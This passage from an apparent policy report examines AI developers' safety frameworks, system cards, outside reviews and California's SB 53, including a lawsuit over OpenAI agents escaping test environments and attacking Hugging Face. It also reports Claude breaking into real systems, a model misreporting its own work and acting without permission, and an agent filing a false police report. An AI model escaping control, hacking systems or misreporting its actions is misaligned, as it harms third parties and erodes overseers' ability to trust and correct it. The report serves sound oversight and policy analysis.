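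OpenAI became more cautious the next month. It told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Four weeks before the model's release, it expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

METR has tried to close the gap by assessing companies at intervals, whether or not they are about to release a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of them adopters, from 16 February to 16 March. METR was concerned with "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. Such an assessment can cover models that never get a system card, but a company could start using a much stronger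 model the day after the assessment period ends.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. It discusses an unnamed "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5, which is more than a system card can offer for a model with no release date.

### Checking the developer's own tests

Testing a model independently doesn't necessarily show whether the developer's own tests were any good. An outside tester might give Halden's model new biology questions and report a new score. A reviewer of Halden's tests would instead ask for the original answers, discover that the 22 percent score counted refusals as wrong answers, and say whether the committee's conclusion followed from the evidence.

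The Future of Life Institute found no company that had commissioned such a review for the model it graded. Meta appeared to come closest, because outside firms helped it interpret and validate biology results, but some of that work also covered test design.

The finding is a little harsh on Anthropic, and to a lesser extent on OpenAI. METR had examined the methods OpenAI used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues from its test results that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In spring 2026 METR reviewed two reports covering Opus 4.6. None of these reviews covered Opus 4.7, the model the Institute graded.

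In one of the spring reviews, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

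METR reached a similar verdict on a harder question in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophe from acting against people's intentions. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

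This is less reassuring than "METR agrees that risk is low" sounds. If the models were safe mostly because they were weak, the conclusion might not hold for the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

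Access soon improved a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

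The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR, an outside reviewer, was disputing which side of a threshold the models were on, the judgment that readers of a system card can least easily check.

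The public can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's wider findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this would keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much more on trust with the November review than with the lightweight October one, which was published in full. This is probably worthwhile as long as METR stays independent, because METR was far better informed in November and so more able to correct the company's claims.

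Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal missed incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

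### When tests changed a decision

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra was fairly close to what a safety framework is meant to produce. Its internal tests in early August changed when and how it released the model, though not whether it did. The company slowed the release after the tests and later paused some other work on models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. On 3 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) and released the model with stronger protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got it first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

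OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported the reasons from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

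The cancellation is strong evidence that safety tests can stop a release, because the model was otherwise better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work alone. It delayed OpenAI, though perhaps not by much, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the news. But the faults that Jain described fall outside the areas covered by OpenAI's published ratings, which are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released a model that had reached its highest level for hacking and withheld one that misled its users, which suggests that capability thresholds did not determine the choice. The choice may well have been right, because safeguards can block many hacking requests but can't easily make an unreliable agent reliable.

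Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Cancelling a public release doesn't by itself stop a company's staff from using the model.

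In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The model could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for $50 or less per run. MacRumors reports that Anthropic restricted access because the model could exploit flaws as well as find them. Apple was among the partners, so makers of widely used software had a chance to fix their products first.

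A restricted release is also good publicity, since it shows future customers how powerful a product is. Still, Anthropic gave up sales to customers outside the release. Its framework probably didn't require this, since it didn't call for a formal decision on cyber risk around that time.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. By October, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a general-release model.

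Earlier, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained versions of gpt-oss on dangerous biology and hacking tasks to estimate the worst someone could do with the weights. It published the findings and released the models that August.

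All of these cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are little evidence about adopters in general. There is no well-known case of a non-adopter holding back a finished model because it failed a safety test. This is weak evidence that none has, because a company that publishes no dangerous-capability results has little reason to announce that a model did badly on those tests, and the public would not learn of a quiet cancellation. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it left out only hacking-related training data and went ahead with the model.

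## Legal duties to publish since 2025 and the first compliance disputes

For most of the period covered so far, a developer that released a model without a system card was at most breaking a promise. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their test results when they release a new frontier model, and to follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union has overlapping rules, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking California's law several times, but no company is known to have paid a penalty under it.

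| Law | Who has the main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
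| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What California requires

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A small developer's report can be very basic, giving the release date, the intended uses and a few similar facts. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarise its assessments of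 catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

SB 53 largely settles whether a preview counts as deployment. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If SB 53 had applied in early 2025, Google and OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the early releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research were evaluations, so both companies would probably have missed the publication deadline.

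SB 53 requires much less in a report. It names no tests and sets no capability thresholds, and a company has to summarise only the assessments that its own framework calls for. Halden, the imaginary developer whose model scored 22 percent at first and 58 percent after proper elicitation, couldn't lawfully publish the first figure alone, because the later results were part of its assessment and the law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if Halden's framework had required only the first test, the company could have stopped there and truthfully reported 22 percent.

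Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, and only from large developers. The bill was stricter before legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

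### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, still has to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each covered model, but they have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary, and it also serves as the company's framework under SB 53.

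The EU's rules therefore help regulators more than readers of system cards. But they also cover models trained with less computing power, since their threshold is a tenth of California's.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident under the New York law, compared with 15 days for most incidents under California's.

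Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

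*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check each company against its own framework. That would help when a company breaks firm promises, but would do little about a framework too vague to break, the weakness Stelling and colleagues found in most of the twelve they scored.

A federal law could still override all three state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal duty to publish a framework. In November, California was still working out how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists open questions, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

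### Would GPT-4.1 have needed a report?

OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025 by saying that it was "not a frontier model". The company would have needed a different argument if SB 53 had been in force, because the law doesn't compare a model with its rivals, and GPT-4.1 could have counted as a frontier model even if it trailed every reasoning model on the market.

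The threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model, including any fine-tuning or other changes made after the original training run. If OpenAI had trained a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 3 × 10²⁵ to turn it into GPT-4.1, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold, although neither stage would have crossed it alone. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

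The next two conditions are easy to settle. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was several billion dollars, far above the threshold. It deployed GPT-4.1 on 14 April, when it let other companies build products on the model, rather than a month later, when the model reached ChatGPT.

The release would also have had to be a "new" model or a "substantially modified" one, and SB 53 defines neither term. GPT-4.1 had its own name, and OpenAI claimed that it beat GPT-4o "across the board", so "new" is the natural description. If OpenAI had called it an update to GPT-4o, whether the change was substantial would have depended on OpenAI's own framework, because the law leaves each large developer to explain how it decides this. OpenAI's current framework gives no clear measure. It says that releasing an updated model may be a reason to run lighter tests, which then help the company decide whether to update its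 report.

OpenAI would probably have had to publish a transparency report for GPT-4.1 if the model was over the computing threshold, but not if it was under. Outsiders couldn't have known which was the case, because a transparency report doesn't have to include the amount of computation, and a company that thinks it is exempt doesn't have to publish one.

The question about modified models arose in practice in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later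 added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

Some of the jump in the score presumably came from letting the model think for longer, which wouldn't necessarily make it a modified model. But if Gallagher is right, Google let people use a new frontier model for seven days before publishing a report. If Google's first answer was right, the company published no new results despite a very large improvement. Defining "substantially modified" by measured performance would have made it much easier to judge whether the model qualified.

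### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published a system card the same day, as the law requires. The dispute was about the law's other main requirement, that a company follow its own framework.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A High model removes obstacles that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI tested the model on hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of these tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, though it scored only slightly higher than its predecessor on web applications (90 percent compared with 87). OpenAI didn't think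 these results proved the model was High, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework requires for models with high cyber risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did put in place separate filters to stop criminals from using the model to hack.

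OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the card, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

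OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to act without its developer's knowledge. The company also disclosed its interpretation on the day of release. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the original wording was clear. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the GPT-4.1 release, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

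Even on OpenAI's reading, the company reasoned inconsistently. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but for autonomy, which it admitted it couldn't measure well, it treated a lack of evidence as good enough. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI advertised the model's fitness for "long-running tasks" and described a feature that allows "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Those phrases make it hard to see why OpenAI was so much less cautious about autonomy, though they don't prove that the model had long-range autonomy in the framework's sense.

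The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced a finding, so companies and critics can still disagree about whether a developer may settle an ambiguity in its own favour in a document it publishes on release day.

### Separate frameworks for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where it does more than the law requires. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose again, OpenAI could argue that the disputed promise was in the voluntary document, not the binding one.

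Anthropic had made a similar move shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher writes that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with the law, is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and doesn't tie risk tiers to binding safeguards. An Illinois-style auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little.

One argument for keeping detailed promises out of a legal document is that they give a company a reason not to look too hard for problems, because a bad test result could lead to a fine or a halted release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that its strict terms created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of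 detailed requirements as an advantage because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good standards.

SB 53 still applies to the voluntary documents. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

OpenAI's new framework soon led to a second complaint. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project had accused the company of at least three violations that year. Under the framework, OpenAI rates risk from tier one to tier three in four areas: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The cards for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers for any of these areas. OpenAI said it was "confident"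 that it complied. It also said that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate these models, was still the foundation of its approach.

The complaint about hacking is mostly about labels. Tier 2 has nearly the same definition as "High" in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 closely resembles "Critical", so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI had no tier to publish for manipulation, because the framework describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and defines no levels for it.

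The complaint is strongest on loss of control. Tier 2 in that category includes the ability to reliably avoid detection, even by systems that monitor the model's reasoning. The Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement but none for a model that evades its developer. If OpenAI assigned a tier internally, SB 53 seems to require it to publish at least a summary of the result. If it didn't assign one, it may not have followed its own framework. Readers had good reason to want the answer for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

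xAI's record in 2026 is also hard to square with the law. Its card for Grok 4.20 followed the public beta by 49 days, and its card for Grok 4.5 came six days after launch. The company may have published the required summaries somewhere else, or it could say that the beta was mainly an evaluation. California has taken no publicly known action over either delay. (xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 before SB 53 became law.)

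### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, mainly over how it conducts its tests and what it told the public about them. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting, and that it assured the public that these experiments were strictly controlled. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped from their test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

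Removing safeguards for a test can be acceptable. Halden had to do it to find out what its model could do, and critics of system cards often complain that companies don't do it enough. But a model without safeguards needs a test environment it can't leave and monitoring by people or software. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew its environment was leaking and continued anyway, that would be a serious failing, however good the system card was.

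The number of incidents is also disputed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was building more isolated environments and adding monitoring. Bonta's office also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the office's description of OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

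Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, the only laws cited on the complaint's title page. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for a case about the attack itself, because its duty to report incidents mostly applies when someone has died or been hurt, or when the harm meets the law's definition of catastrophe, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The duty also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the gap as a mistake. OpenAI had argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

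The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the suit's two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order on how it must run its tests would probably matter more than either sum.

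Private groups are trying the same approach. In November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations prepared a suit under the unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and lists other incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the police in Philadelphia. All five developers have published frameworks.

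### What compulsory publication does to the comparison

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI now each risk a fine if they publish no framework or release a new frontier model without an account of its risks. If one of them publishes a system card on time in 2026, it may be doing so because of its framework, the law or habit. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes SB 53 as formalising what developers such as Anthropic already did while compelling others, such as xAI, to do the same. For a company that the law compelled to publish, a framework published in 2026 is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

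The laws also affect framework adopters and non-adopters unevenly. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but DeepSeek or Mistral would owe a transparency report only for a model over the computing threshold, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a model exceeds it. California would also find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou than from one in San Francisco. In practice, the law burdens developers that already had frameworks the most, so the gap between adopters and non-adopters could widen in 2026 even if the frameworks themselves had no effect.

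Evidence from before the laws took effect is therefore more useful for judging what companies do by choice. The clearest evidence predates 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began. xAI published its first card and final framework on 20 August, so European law may have influenced even those. Evidence from the rest of 2025 is still fairly informative, because the EU could not yet impose fines and its rules rarely require a company to publish a full card.

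Since then, some developers have done more than any of these laws requires. OpenAI keeps a public log of corrections to its cards, and Anthropic has given METR's staff desks and access to its internal tools, though SB 53 requires neither. A company can comply with a short summary of its results, so detailed scores, comparisons with human experts and a proper description of elicitation remain largely voluntary.

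## Whether a framework explains the difference between companies

Companies with a safety framework publish more about dangerous capabilities than companies without one. We can't observe what the same companies would have published without a framework, so we can only judge whether it is the reason through indirect comparisons, all of which have weaknesses. Frameworks probably influence which dangers a company tests for. There is much less reason to think they make a company publish on time, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have published a good deal without them.

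### What "reliably" could mean

The claim that "adopters reliably outperform non-adopters" is clearly true if it means that adopters do better on average. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, every adopter had published results in at least three of five areas of danger, while none of the four non-adopters had published any as part of a risk assessment.

The claim could also mean that every company with a framework does better than every company without one. That is true of the July 2026 risk-assessment grades, but not of the overall scores, where xAI trails Z.ai and Alibaba, or of the December 2025 risk-assessment grades. It is also not true of some individual models. Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, though only as a benchmark result, while OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1.

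The third meaning, that adopters have no serious lapses, is false, and it may be the one that matters most to people who rely on a company's safety information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published dangerous-capability results on release day for 15 of the 19 main releases listed earlier, and the four exceptions include Google's flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI, with Grok 4.20, and Meta, with Llama 4, also had serious lapses while they had frameworks. Of the five adopters, only Anthropic has no comparable gap in what it published.

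So companies with a framework have better records on average, and usually in a direct comparison with a company without one. But they are not reliable in the way that matters most to someone about to use a new model. The remaining question is whether frameworks cause the average difference.

### Careful companies may have chosen frameworks

The most obvious rival explanation is a selection effect, in which the companies that adopted a framework already differed from those that didn't, and adopted it partly because of that difference. A company that already tests for dangerous capabilities gives up little by promising to do so.

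OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported safety tests before they adopted frameworks. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card, with tests related to weapons and hacking, in March 2023, nine months before its first framework. Google DeepMind published a paper on tests of its Gemini models for persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy themselves in March 2024, two months before its framework. Meta reported its two trials with people seven months before adopting its framework. The evidence on Anthropic is less specific. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, a year before its framework, but red-teaming can mean looking for offensive answers or for dangerous abilities.

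*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53 percent. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 percent, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scored above average before they had published frameworks, which they did in February 2025.

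Besides testing, these scores cover watermarks, rewards for finding bugs and the security of model weights, on which Meta scored zero. Cohere and Nvidia also signed at the White House and later published frameworks, but neither was in the top six. Still, the top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wang and colleagues scored, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. A company that joins one safety initiative seems likely to join the next, and publishing a framework may reflect the same attitude.

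Selection explains much less about xAI, which published no dangerous-capability results for Grok 3 but published them for Grok 4 and later flagship models. Selection also doesn't rule out a role for frameworks at the careful companies, where a written policy could protect a good habit once competition makes it harder to keep. The lapses of spring 2025 show that OpenAI's and Google's frameworks didn't always do that.

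### Country, money and open weights

All five adopters in the Index are American companies or, in Google DeepMind's case, part of one. The four non-adopters are Chinese or French. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their government through other channels. But the rules they follow don't make up for the missing promises. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but it requires testing only for cyberattacks.

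Nationality can't be the whole explanation, because Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi have both published frameworks, while the American company Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one, according to METR's list. Wan and colleagues also found that American companies had only a slight advantage in general transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. Lack of money is also a poor explanation. A small developer might reasonably say it can't afford testing, but Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies and published no more than DeepSeek did.

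Open weights are a stronger alternative explanation. The companies that haven't adopted a framework release many models for anyone to download, and a developer that does this may think testing is the job of whoever uses the model. Meta's record fits this explanation, because its reporting improved at about the time it stopped releasing its flagship model's weights.

But that explanation mostly fails when open models are compared with one another. Among the open models that Chae and colleagues examined, the cards from Meta and Google had far more safety-related text than Alibaba's. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how harmful they could become. Open weights may make a developer less motivated to test, but they don't prevent it from testing or publishing.

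### An outcome that frameworks don't target

If adopters are simply more responsible companies, they should also do better on matters that their frameworks don't cover. The Index's grades for current harms are a suitable test of this. They reflect scores on ordinary safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military use and incident handling. Safety frameworks are mostly about catastrophes and have little to do with these matters.

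Pairing each adopter with each non-adopter gives 20 pairs. The adopter has the higher grade for current harms in 13 pairs, the same grade in two and a lower grade in five. For risk assessment, the adopter has the higher grade in all 20. The adopters' lead is therefore larger in risk assessment, where frameworks apply.

The companies behind these numbers matter more than the totals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat all four non-adopters on both measures, which is what general carefulness would produce. Meta and xAI account for all five of the lower grades. Both were worse than Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms and better than them on risk assessment. General carefulness can't explain that combination, so something more specific must have pushed those two companies to test and publish. It could have been their frameworks, or it could have been critics and legislators who were asking for the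 same tests. (Meta and xAI also run large social networks, which gives them more opportunities to cause the harms in question.)

Frameworks don't target general openness either, and they don't seem to make companies more open. In the 2025 index by Wan and colleagues, the six companies with frameworks averaged about 34 out of 100, and the seven without averaged about 46. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and have no framework. Without them, the average for companies lacking a framework drops to about 23.

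### Counting tests that a framework requires

A sceptic could say that the comparison is circular, because frameworks call for tests for certain dangers and the Index then counts tests for much the same dangers. On this view, the comparison shows whether companies follow their frameworks, but not whether following them reduces those dangers.

What companies test for matches their frameworks fairly closely. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google's framework covers manipulation and OpenAI's does not. Of the two, only Google had published manipulation tests for its flagship model by the following summer. OpenAI had rated deep research for persuasion in February 2025, but it dropped persuasion from its framework's categories that April. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and so did the few paragraphs on dangerous capabilities in the Llama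 4 card. Meta later added provisions on loss of control to its framework, and its Muse Spark report covered that too. Anthropic is an exception, since it tested Claude Opus 4.7 for manipulation although its framework called for no decision on the subject.

This pattern is the best evidence that frameworks affect what companies publish. If a framework's requirement leads a company to run a test and publish it, the framework has changed the company's public record. The circularity would undermine a conclusion that adopters' models are safer, because a company can run every test on its list and still release a dangerous model. Causation could also run the other way, if companies write into their frameworks the tests they already intend to run.

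Companies' own explanations also show frameworks affecting decisions. A framework can give a company a reason to do more, or permission to do less than its critics expect. OpenAI's framework gave it a reason to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, but the company also quoted the framework to explain why GPT-4.1 had no system card. Anthropic's policy allowed a shorter set of tests for Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's seems to have allowed it to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests.

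### Lapses that nobody looks for

A company that breaks a commitment is more likely to be noticed than one that never made any. In February 2025 the Midas Project (2025) published a tracker of the sixteen original Seoul signatories and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed nothing, so the tracker could not find them in breach.

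This bias makes adopters look worse, so it can't explain why they do better. It matters mainly for the third meaning of "reliably", because a list of known lapses will overrepresent adopters. The bias has also varied over time. A forum post about the Seoul promises, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, complained that people gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google credit for having safety plans while almost entirely ignoring what the plans said and whether the companies followed them. So in 2024, a framework may have brought a company more praise than scrutiny.

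Adopters' influence on other companies could also hide part of a framework's effect. If Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro because OpenAI and Anthropic had made such precautions normal, then frameworks improved a non-adopter's conduct, and the gap between the groups understates their effect. There is little sign of this in published tests so far, since the non-adopters in the Index had published almost nothing. Competitors can also weaken an adopter's policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that adopters' frameworks now let the companies relax some requirements if their competitors don't apply similar ones.

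### Grouping companies by what they signed

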